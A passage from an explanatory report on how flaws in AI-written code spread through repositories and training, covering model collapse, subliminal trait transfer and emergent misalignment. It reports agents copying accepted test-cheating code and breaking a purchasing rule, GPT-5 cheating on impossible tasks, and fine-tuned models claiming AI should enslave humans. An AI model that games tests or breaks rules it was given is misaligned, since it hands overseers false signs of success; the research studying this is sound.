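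Better support comes from a task where agents did not need to learn how to cheat. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as purchasing assistants under a rule that favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Any model can work out how to pick the cheaper supplier, so news about other companies could only change whether doing so seemed acceptable or safe. Under weak enforcement, news that a peer company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. News that a peer had escaped an audit clearly lowered compliance in only two models. News about peers can therefore change behaviour without teaching models how to cheat, although news of punishment had a larger effect than news of impunity.

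Simple conformity is a weaker explanation, because in the warning experiment with six teammates, 61 of 80 agents followed the one who had cheated rather than the five who had obeyed the rule. Those five had failed the test, which again points to the method as the explanation.

### What carries over to ordinary repositories

Merging code into a repository marks it as accepted, much like Vaid's "accepted" label. A single accepted example is therefore likely to have a similar effect in a repository, at least when a later agent has a similar problem and opens that code. Rejection should work better in a repository than in these experiments, because Vaid kept rejected cheats in the shared record, whereas a project normally leaves rejected code out of the files that later agents read.

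The very high rates probably won't carry over to most tasks, because honest code can usually pass a project's tests. Hu and colleagues' mathematical model shows why this matters. Suppose each agent reads *k* earlier submissions that passed, and a small share *x* of those are cheats. The chance that an agent sees a cheat is about *kx*. If it then copies the cheat with probability *θ*, and honest work passes with probability *u*₀, the share of cheats among the next passing submissions is about *kθx*/*u*₀. Each step therefore multiplies the share by

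*R* = *kθ*/*u*₀.

The share grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if *R* is below 1. For example, if agents read five submissions and copy a lone cheat 10% of the time, *R* is 0.56 when honest work passes 90% of the time, and 1.67 when it passes 30% of the time. In Vaid's experiments, honest work never passed, so there was nothing to dilute the cheats. (The formula also assumes that agents never cheat without an example. Vaid's agents sometimes did, in which case cheating would settle at a low level instead of washing out.)

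Hu and colleagues' results broadly match the formula. Across all their tasks, honest work that passed generally reduced the share of cheats. On tasks that a model solved honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains. It grew in some chains with Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the copied code gained more persuasive comments justifying the cheat. When an agent combined several candidates into a final answer, it almost never kept a cheat if an honest candidate had also passed.

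Failure also made cautious models more likely to cheat. GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied a cheat on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed and it could retry, it cheated in roughly 15% to 25% of cases with examples from the same source.

The danger in a real project therefore depends on how often its tests reject correct work. Benchmarks built from real repositories suggest that this isn't rare. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because their tests demand details that the task never mentioned. In an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Ordinary projects probably have fewer such tests, because benchmark builders reuse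 tests written for one change, while a developer on an ordinary project can explain what a test requires or correct it.

An agent that finds a faulty test in a repository may be more likely to cheat than Vaid's lone agents were. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of impossible tasks based on real repositories, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems like the ones Vaid used. On another set of repository tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to stop and ask for human help cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

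Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that agents can't read. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer legitimate problems. Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided most of that loss, but it left other ways to cheat.

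## Training new models on the output of older ones

Insecure functions, invented package names and accepted cheats can also reach later agents through training, even if those agents never read the original files. Most research on this route is about text or images rather than code. It examines what happens to models when much of their training data comes from earlier models, which is a broader question than whether one flaw spreads.

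### How rare patterns disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), the best-known paper on this problem, describes model collapse in two stages. Models first lose rare patterns. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a rare but safe way of writing a length check makes up 0.1% of all code snippets. A model that has learned this share perfectly writes 1,000 snippets, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them contains the safe idiom is

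0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

If the idiom is missing from the sample, the next model can't write it, in this simplified account. If it does appear, it may appear once, twice or three times by chance, and the next model learns to use it at that rate instead of the true one. When the process repeats, the idiom has a 53% chance of being gone after two samples and an 84% chance after ten.

If this process runs long enough, one pattern replaces all the others. Each pattern's chance of taking over equals its starting share, regardless of whether it is safe. A missing length check that starts at 60% has a 60% chance, while the safe idiom, which starts at 0.1%, has a 0.1% chance.

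With 10,000 snippets instead of 1,000, the chance of missing the idiom falls from 37% to about 1 in 22,000. Real training sets are far larger, so the patterns at risk of being missed are much rarer than one in a thousand, such as the correct way to call a function that only a few projects use.

Shumailov and colleagues identify two further sources of error. First, a model may be unable to represent the data. If the data has two peaks and the model can represent only one, it will assign probability to the gap between them, where there was no data. Second, the training procedure may not find the best version of the model. These errors add patterns that were never in the original data, and the next model learns them as if they were real.

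Both effects appeared when the team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, by training it further on Wikipedia text. They then trained each later generation on the previous one's output. Over nine generations, the models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, the continuation of a prompt about medieval church towers was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

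The models' perplexity, which measures how badly they predict real text, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

### Keeping the old data

In the main version of that experiment, each generation's output replaced the older data. In practice, though, older data stays online after a model is trained. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data with accumulating it, which means adding each generation's output to the original data and all earlier output.

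They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The models' error on held-out stories rose with each generation under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the team tested replacement with purely synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

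The team can prove why this happens in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model fits *T* real data points with *d* input variables and noise of variance σ². It then generates *T* new outputs by adding fresh noise to its own predictions, the next model fits those, and so on. The first model's expected error is

*e* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1).

If data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, so generation *n* has an error of *n* × *e*. If data accumulate, generation *i* supplies only a fraction 1/*i* of the data available to the model trained at that point. Its noise therefore shifts the fit by only 1/*i* as much, and because the error is squared, the total is

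*e* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) ≤ *e* × π²/6 ≈ 1.64*e*.

| Generation | Replace | Replace, with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × *e* | 1 × *e* | 1 × *e* |
| 10 | 10 × *e* | 2.9 × *e* | 1.55 × *e* |
| 100 | 100 × *e* | 5.2 × *e* | 1.63 × *e* |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 × *e* |

Models can still get worse when there is a limit on the error. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but details like glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating synthetic data produces a worse model than training on real data alone.

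The proof also assumes random noise, which is as likely to push the fit one way as the other. But when models reproduce a flaw more often than it appears in their training data, every generation pushes in the same direction. Suppose 10% of the original functions lack a length check, and each model omits it 1.1 times as often as its training data does. After ten rounds of replacement, the share in the training data is 26%. With accumulation and equal amounts of code per round, it is 12.2%. Accumulation greatly slows the rise but doesn't stop it, and after 100 rounds the share would be about 15%. The π²/6 limit therefore doesn't show that a biased habit will stop spreading.

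Another remedy is to add fresh human data in every round of training. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists this and accumulation as the two main approaches. For code, adding human data depends on people continuing to write code themselves.

### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on it and found eight definitions. Three define it as a rise in a model's average error on real data, whether by any amount, catastrophically or without limit. One concerns how much a model gains from extra data. The other four are a general loss of variety, the loss or blurring of major patterns, the loss of rare patterns, and the appearance of things that real data never contained.

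Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. In one earlier study, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the study called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

A single proof can also meet different definitions for different reasons. Shumailov and colleagues showed that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, the curve's width shrinks to nothing and its distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the curve's centre wanders further and further away, not because the width shrinks.

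Even the most pessimistic result concerns the replace regime, in which each generation of models learns only from the previous one's text. In *Why language models collapse when trained on recursively generated text*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) offer a proof that every language model that writes one token at a time will collapse under this regime. In their experiments, the last models were no more useful as a starting point for new tasks than models with random weights. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who also found that replacement does harm.

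Schaeffer and colleagues add that total collapse could take extremely long. In the sampling example, the expected time grows in proportion to the sample size and to the variety in the original data. By a standard approximation, two equally common patterns would coexist for about 1,400 generations on average with samples of 1,000. They estimate that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. These figures describe the time until only one pattern is left, whereas the rare idiom in the same example was more likely than not to be gone after two rounds.

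Their forecast reflects this difference. They don't expect average error to explode, but they do expect models to lose rare patterns, and they say it is unclear how many or how fast. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent, but the forecast still seems reasonable. For code, the loss of rare patterns matters more than average error, because a model can score well on average and still have lost an unusual but necessary security check.

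### Checking data before training on it

Companies can choose which model output to train on. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue that model output contains plenty of good data if something can pick it out. They trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task with a checkable answer. The model often produced a right answer but often failed to select it. When it generated 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was accurate to within 1% in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most likely was right in only 19.2%.

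They also worked out how good a checker has to be when each answer is simply right or wrong. Let *p* be the share of generated answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the checker keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept answers becomes perfectly accurate if *p* is below

*p*\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly wrong if *p* is above it. For example, a checker that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a threshold of 75%, so the method works even if nearly three-quarters of the generated answers are wrong. At the threshold, equal numbers of right and wrong answers get through.

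This result is encouraging, but it applies only partly to code. The classifier outputs the majority answer, so a minority of errors don't change its output. A code model trained on data in which 20% of functions lack a length check may well omit the check about 20% of the time. If the checker can't detect the flaw at all, ψ equals φ and filtering has no effect on how common it is.

A more capable model isn't always a better checker. Feng and colleagues trained models on news summaries that Llama 2 had written, and got worse results when Llama 3 selected the summaries than when Llama 2 selected its own. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses linear regression and likewise finds that the benefit of checking depends on the checker's bias and how strictly it selects.

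### Ten generations of model-written text

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, used the theory of iterated learning to predict which parts of a language disappear when models train on the output of earlier ones, which average error can't show. They ran chains of ten generations with two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them to create the next generation. Only the text passed between generations, as in a chain of human learners who all begin with the same prior.

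The main measure is how systematically a language uses similar forms for similar meanings. In a systematic language, "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The bank sent a bill to the tenant" describe similar events with the same sentence structure. A score near 0 means form and meaning are unrelated. Human text scored about 0.43.

| Generation of LLaMA-2 | No filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.41 | 0.41 |
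| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, the language first became more systematic and then less so. The early rise could have come from cleaning up messy text, so the team also started chains from artificial text that was already completely regular. The score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

The quality filter used a larger model to score each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent and whether it could be summarised faithfully. The team then kept the best 70%. Keeping a random 70% instead gave no clear improvement, with a final score of 0.33, so the benefit came from which passages the filter selected rather than from having less text. Guo and colleagues argue that repeated learning favours language that is easy to learn, and that only a test of usefulness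 keeps it informative. This fits the earlier experiment with invented words for shapes.

Rare patterns disappeared fastest. In the unfiltered chains, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Irregular verb forms fell by 42.7%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived to the tenth, as bottleneck theory predicts for common exceptions. The quality filter reduced the loss of irregular forms to 15.3%. A passage with "wringed" in it is still understandable, so a test of usefulness is unlikely to reject it.

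These are small models from 2023, and current ones may degrade more slowly or in other ways. Each generation also restarts from the same original model, so it still has whatever that model learned from human text. The early rise may be the most useful warning for anyone monitoring a real training process, because someone who stopped measuring after three generations would have concluded that training on model output improves language.

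### Code models trained on their own code

Few researchers have run such chains with code. In the main experiment, reported in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) put four open code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters through five rounds each. In every round, the model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they started each round from the model produced by the previous one, so damage could build up in the weights as well as the data.

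Some runs had no filter. Others used a fixed rule, keeping either Python code that compiled or code that wasn't too short or repetitive. In the remaining runs, the model filtered its own work, keeping either the quarter it found most predictable or the quarter it rated most strongly as "good" rather than "bad". The table gives the share of problems solved on HumanEval+ and then on MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems. For each kind of filter, it shows the version with the best final HumanEval+ score.

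| Model | Before | No filter | Fixed rule | Model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% / 29.4% | 7.3% / 1.9% | 7.9% / 3.4% | 10.4% / 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2% / 58.2% | 4.3% / 8.2% | 9.8% / 12.7% | 12.2% / 7.1% |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4% / 49.2% | 10.4% / 17.2% | 9.2% / 9.8% | 12.2% / 6.6% |
| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7% / 38.8% | 13.4% / 21.4% | 17.1% / 9.0% | 13.4% / 17.5% |

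Every model got much worse with every filter, but the more specific conclusions are less well supported. Song and colleagues argue that training needs outside checks because a model that reviews its own code may end up approving everything. A filter that is equally likely to accept anything the model writes is mathematically the same as no filter, but the results don't show that self-review did more harm than fixed rules. Filters based on the model's own scores gave the best HumanEval+ result for three of the four models. On MBPP+, two models did best with no filter.

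Many of these differences could be noise. The reported scores all correspond to whole numbers of HumanEval+'s 164 problems, which suggests one attempt per problem, although the paper describes 200 attempts. With one attempt each, SantaCoder's scores of 10.4% and 7.3% would mean it solved 17 and 12 problems. With the compile filter, its score rose from 5.5% in the third round to 9.8% in the fourth.

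The size of the decline may also depend as much on the training as on the data. Song and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps on only 5,000 programs per round, and SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score fell from 17.1% to 9.2% after a single unfiltered round. They report no matching run on 5,000 human programs, so training on human code might have caused some of the same decline. Each round's programs also replaced the last, so the experiment can't show what would happen if they had accumulated. In one run, replacing 5% of each round's programs with fresh, verified ones didn't help. This is surprising given how much 10% of the original text helped OPT-125m, but it is only one run.

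Training on model-written code can also work well. Song and colleagues cite Magicoder, for which GPT models wrote new problems inspired by snippets of real code. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 70.7% of HumanEval, the original version of the benchmark. Magicoder's training was a single round with a stronger model as the teacher and human code as the starting point, while Song and colleagues' chains had neither of these advantages.

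### What gets past compilers and tests

Unlike prose, code can be tested by running it, but Song and colleagues' filters made little use of this. One filter used Python's compile step, which checks only whether the syntax is valid. In one sample of programs from a model trained with this filter, about 88% counted as passing a test run, but 76% had stopped because a package they tried to import wasn't available. Such a package might be real but not installed, or the model might have invented it, as happened with react-codeshift.

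Stronger filters exist, and each has its own blind spots.

| Filter | What it removes | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Invalid syntax; in languages like C, also many type errors | Wrong answers; missing length checks |
| Tests | Wrong results on the inputs tried | Faults on other inputs; duplicated code; huge functions |
| Security scanner | Flaws that match its rules | Flaws without a rule, or that depend on several files |
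| Limits on length and repetition | Fragments and endless repetition | Almost any flaw in code of ordinary length |
| The model's own score | Code the model finds unlikely or bad | The model's own habits |

Keeping only the code that a model predicts best could make style narrower. If a company keeps just the most predictable quarter, it discards rare idioms by design, whether they are good or bad. Tests wouldn't bring them back, because a program written in the most ordinary way passes just as well.

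Tests can even favour a flaw. Filtering multiplies each kind of program's share by its chance of being accepted, then rescales the total to 100%. Suppose 10% of generated functions lack a length check. The check is one more thing to get wrong, so 80% of the functions without it pass their tests, compared with 70% of those with it. The flawed share after filtering is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 11.3%.

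If each new model reproduces the share of insecure functions in its training data, and its output replaces that data, the share reaches about 30% after ten rounds. These pass rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured whether insecure code passes tests more often. In the same calculation, adding a test that targets the flaws and rejects only half of the insecure functions would cut their share from 10% to about 0.3% in five rounds, provided secure and insecure functions otherwise pass at the same rate.

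Poor structure is probably harder to filter out than a missing check. Poorly structured code can pass every test, so a training set selected by running tests would include it. A company could automatically reject complex functions, but agents could satisfy that rule just by splitting them up.

### What is known about current practice

AI companies reveal little about how they choose code for training, so outsiders mostly have to infer it. Schaeffer and colleagues believe that leading companies keep their older data, add new human and synthetic data, and filter more carefully over time. Meta's published figures for its Llama models do show growth, from 1.4 trillion training tokens for the first version to 15 trillion for the third. Schaeffer and colleagues also know of no leading model trained by continuing from its predecessor's weights, as Song and colleagues did. If they are right, companies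 come much closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. But their paper dates from March 2025, before agents wrote so much code, and it relies on their impression of industry practice rather than a survey.

Companies also filter the data they have accumulated and train on only a sample of it. In simulations of this, average error seems to level off, but Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody had proved that it must.

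Repositories fit the accumulate regime less well than web pages do, because agents edit old code as well as adding new code. The project's history keeps the old version, but a company that downloads only the latest files will miss it. Companies also collect more than code. The training data for StarCoder2, an open model, included issues, commits and pull-request text. Agents now write plenty of those too, and no compiler can check them.

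Removing agents' work from the data would be difficult, because much of it appears under a developer's name. Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2024 that it was unclear how to track model-written content at scale. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading companies hold large collections from before AI text was common, and these should protect patterns that were well established by then. Those collections can't protect newer patterns. If a library came out in 2026 and agents wrote most of the early code that uses it, a new model may not have many human examples to learn from, and it could learn a mistake in that code as the normal way to use the library.

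## Hidden traits that pass through training data

Mistakes in agents' code are visible, so a good enough filter could remove them before another model trains on it. But some traits can pass from one model to another through data that show no sign of them. Training on openly insecure code can also change how a model behaves outside coding. Researchers have produced both effects in experiments, though under conditions quite unlike ordinary training on public repositories.

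### Preferences that pass through numbers and code

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. A teacher model with a trait such as a preference for owls generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, code or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then tends to show the trait too. Misaligned teachers, which gave harmful or deceptive answers, also passed on their misalignment this way.

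The service the team used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 is no longer available, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with open models. They told each teacher to love a particular animal or person, collected 30,000 number sequences and kept 10,000 after filtering. A control student trained on sequences from the same model without that instruction.

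The effect varied widely by trait and model. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for the student whose teacher had the Trump instruction. But Qwen students trained on sequences from the elephant, dog and tiger teachers named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral 8B barely changed for any trait.

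The signal would be hard for a filter to detect. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's sequences from the control's, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The result also holds for code. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) generated programs with a teacher model that had a preference for cats. They removed every program containing the word "cat", then used another model to find subtler references. Student models trained on the remaining code still acquired the preference.

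So a bias can pass through code that looks clean. However, Nature Asia's summary of the original study lists the simplicity of its traits as a limitation, and a favourite animal is much simpler than a programming habit. Two other experiments tested traits closer to a programming habit. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), an agent with an unsafe habit did safe tasks that gave it no reason to use it. A student trained on records of those tasks inherited the habit, even though strict keyword filters had cleaned the records. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to general instructions.

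Suppose a company trains a new model on code written by an older model that often omits length checks, but the company keeps only the functions that include them. If programming habits pass on as these traits do, the new model could still become more likely to omit the checks. None of these experiments tested this case.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a starting model. They also proved a result that helps to explain this. Suppose both begin with the same weights, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For an input *x*, the teacher's output then changes by about *J*(*x*)Δ, where *J*(*x*) records how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the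 teacher's, its weights change by

δ = η Σ *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)Δ,

where η sets the size of the step and the sum runs over the training inputs. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · δ = η Σ |*J*(*x*)Δ|² ≥ 0.

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about.

Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, where *a* controls the trait and the model outputs the number *a* + *b*. Learning the trait raises the teacher's *a* by 0.1, so its output also rises by 0.1. A student that learns to match that output raises *a* and *b* by 0.05 each, and so picks up half the trait. If the student were a different model that outputs *b* − *a*, matching the same rise would lower *a* and weaken the trait.

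*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof applies near the shared starting weights and doesn't guarantee the result of a whole training run. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested full runs with a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights but trained only on images of random noise, learning to match three extra outputs of the teacher that had nothing to do with digits. It still recognised 55% of digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that pushed towards digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

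Blank and colleagues trace most of the effect in language models to a single shift in internal activity. An instruction to love cats causes this shift, which makes the model favour cats and slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student model trained on those numbers learns a similar shift, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's preference for cats. Other models represent the same ideas differently, so training on these numbers is much less likely to make them favour cats.

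A shared starting model isn't strictly necessary, though. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on number sequences. They counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. These are the results for students from the Pythia family of models:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
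|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last column leaves out students that didn't beat the controls, so it overstates the average effect, especially in the lower rows. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came after so much training that the students' general language ability had declined.

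Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote one million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a student from the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

Ordinary language seems to carry traits between model families more easily. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which filtered text passed traits from one family to another, so comments and documentation might pass on more than code does. But it is harder to show that prose contains no hint of the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested faithful paraphrases within a single model, and only two of five animal preferences passed strongly. Even in that study, the researchers couldn't fully rule out subtle differences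 in meaning.

### A fragile effect

The training method also matters. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same standing instruction used in training, but only 12.9% with no instruction, close to the original model's 8.9%. However, Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model.

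Developers may be able to suppress the effect by constraining training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a constraint that does this while preserving performance on the intended task. Another method, which kept the student close to its original behaviour early in training, mostly delayed the effect in Kitkana and Arora's classifier, which still reached 49% accuracy. A different method did stop the effect in that classifier, but it requires developers to know in advance which trait to remove.

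### Insecure code and behaviour outside coding

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment, an effect they named and first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained undisclosed vulnerabilities. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. The rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models.

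Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intention matters as well as the code, since giving someone insecure code looks malicious when they only asked for ordinary help.

A later test weakens that contrast. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) put the unrelated questions to GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version, but worded them as requests for class materials. The misalignment rate rose from nearly zero to 7.1%. For GPT-4o it was only 0.3%. A legitimate request in the training data therefore greatly reduces the effect but doesn't always remove it.

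The similarity between training and use also matters in ordinary language. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on harmful answers about one topic (medicine, finance or sport) and one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment carried over more strongly to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. If this extends to code, a model that learns bad conduct from coding one kind of application may be more likely to repeat it when coding another kind than when discussing the first.

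### Adding harmless data

Harmless data reduces emergent misalignment, but ordinary tests can exaggerate the improvement. Askin and colleagues found that further training on good answers from almost any topic and task brought misalignment close to zero. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the training examples were insecure.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the usual questions, its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure. They then repeated the questions with a reminder of code, an instruction to format each answer as a piece of Python text. The rate rose to 25.0% for the 90% mixture and was 22.3% when 20% of the examples were insecure. Even a mixture with 5% insecure code produced some misaligned answers.

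Training on harmless examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions asked with the Python instruction. Another method, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected. It lowered misalignment on the usual questions, but prompts that resembled the instruction could bring the behaviour back, sometimes even when they meant the opposite.

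A coding agent constantly reads code and text related to it, so a test that uses only ordinary conversation could easily miss a change in how the agent behaves while coding.

### How public repositories differ

In Dubiński and colleagues' mixture, all the insecure examples were code and all the harmless ones were conversations, so the presence of code was a reliable sign of bad behaviour. Public repositories mix sound and flawed functions, often in the same file, and most of the flaws look like oversights, like the missing check in `read_name`. A model trained on them should therefore be much less likely to associate coding with malice. Betley and colleagues note that most experiments used data at least partly generated by models, and that the effect of other data needs further study.

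A model can still learn a narrower association. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, recipes contained poison only if they also contained fish. When the poisoned recipes made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o answered general questions safely, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. A model might similarly behave worse on one recognisable kind of project if the insecure code in its training data is concentrated there.

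The number of authors matters more for hidden traits. The experiments typically give a student one teacher, whereas public code comes from many people and models. Under the proof's approximation, a teacher that wrote 2% of the examples would push the student about 2% as hard as it would alone, and other authors would push in other directions. But 2% of 100 million files is two million, far more than the 10,000 sequences in many experiments. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that a hidden trait became easier to detect in the student as the number of independent examples grew, although transfer between model families was noisier. A small number of planted documents can also affect a large model. It is therefore unclear how much a small share protects the student when the total is so large.

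A model trained from new initial weights also lacks the shared starting point that makes transfer strong. A company that fine-tunes a model on code from another version of the same starting model comes much closer to the experimental conditions. Checking that code may not be enough to prevent transfer. Having the new model write its own training text is not enough either, because Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passed to student models that wrote all the text while the teacher only scored it.

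For public code, visible flaws are probably the larger problem. If a new model omits length checks, it more likely learned to do so from many functions without them than from a hidden signal in functions that have them.

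## Calculating when a flaw spreads, settles or washes out

Most of the studies so far measured single steps, such as how often an agent writes flawed code after reading flawed code. Simple models can turn these rates into long-run predictions. The predictions below are extrapolations, because nobody has run the chains they describe long enough to check them.

### When each generation replaces the last

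GPT-5.6 Sol's C and C++ results provide both of the rates that the two-state chain needs. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, 9% of its attempts were flawed when the similar code was secure and 58% when it was insecure. So *u*, the chance that clean input yields flawed output, is 0.09, and *v*, the chance that flawed input yields clean output, is 0.42. If each generation of code replaces the last and serves as the only example for the next, the flawed share follows

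*x*ₙ₊₁ = 0.09 + 0.49*x*ₙ.

With a general reminder to follow good security practice, the two flawed rates were 0% and 32%.

| Generation | All code began flawed | All code began clean | All code began flawed, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 9% | 32% |
| 2 | 37% | 13% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 16% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% | 0.3% |
| Long run | 17.6% | 17.6% | 0% |

The flaw washes out with the reminder, but without it the flaw settles at 17.6%, whether the project starts clean or completely flawed.

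Both long-run figures are uncertain. Each rate comes from 100 attempts, five at each of 20 tasks, and code that failed to compile counted as flawed. Moving both rates to the ends of their 95% margins gives a long-run level between 8% and 33%. The 0% is also uncertain, because a true rate of 3% could produce no flaws in 100 attempts. The share would then settle at about 4% instead of zero.

In this model, the gap between an agent's scores in secure and insecure surroundings is the fraction of the seed's influence that survives each generation. The five agents had gaps of 25 to 49 points, so the seed's influence would at least halve every time. The flaw would then persist mainly because agents sometimes write flawed code even after secure examples. If GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 1% of the time, and nothing else changed, the long-run share would fall from 17.6% to 2.3%.

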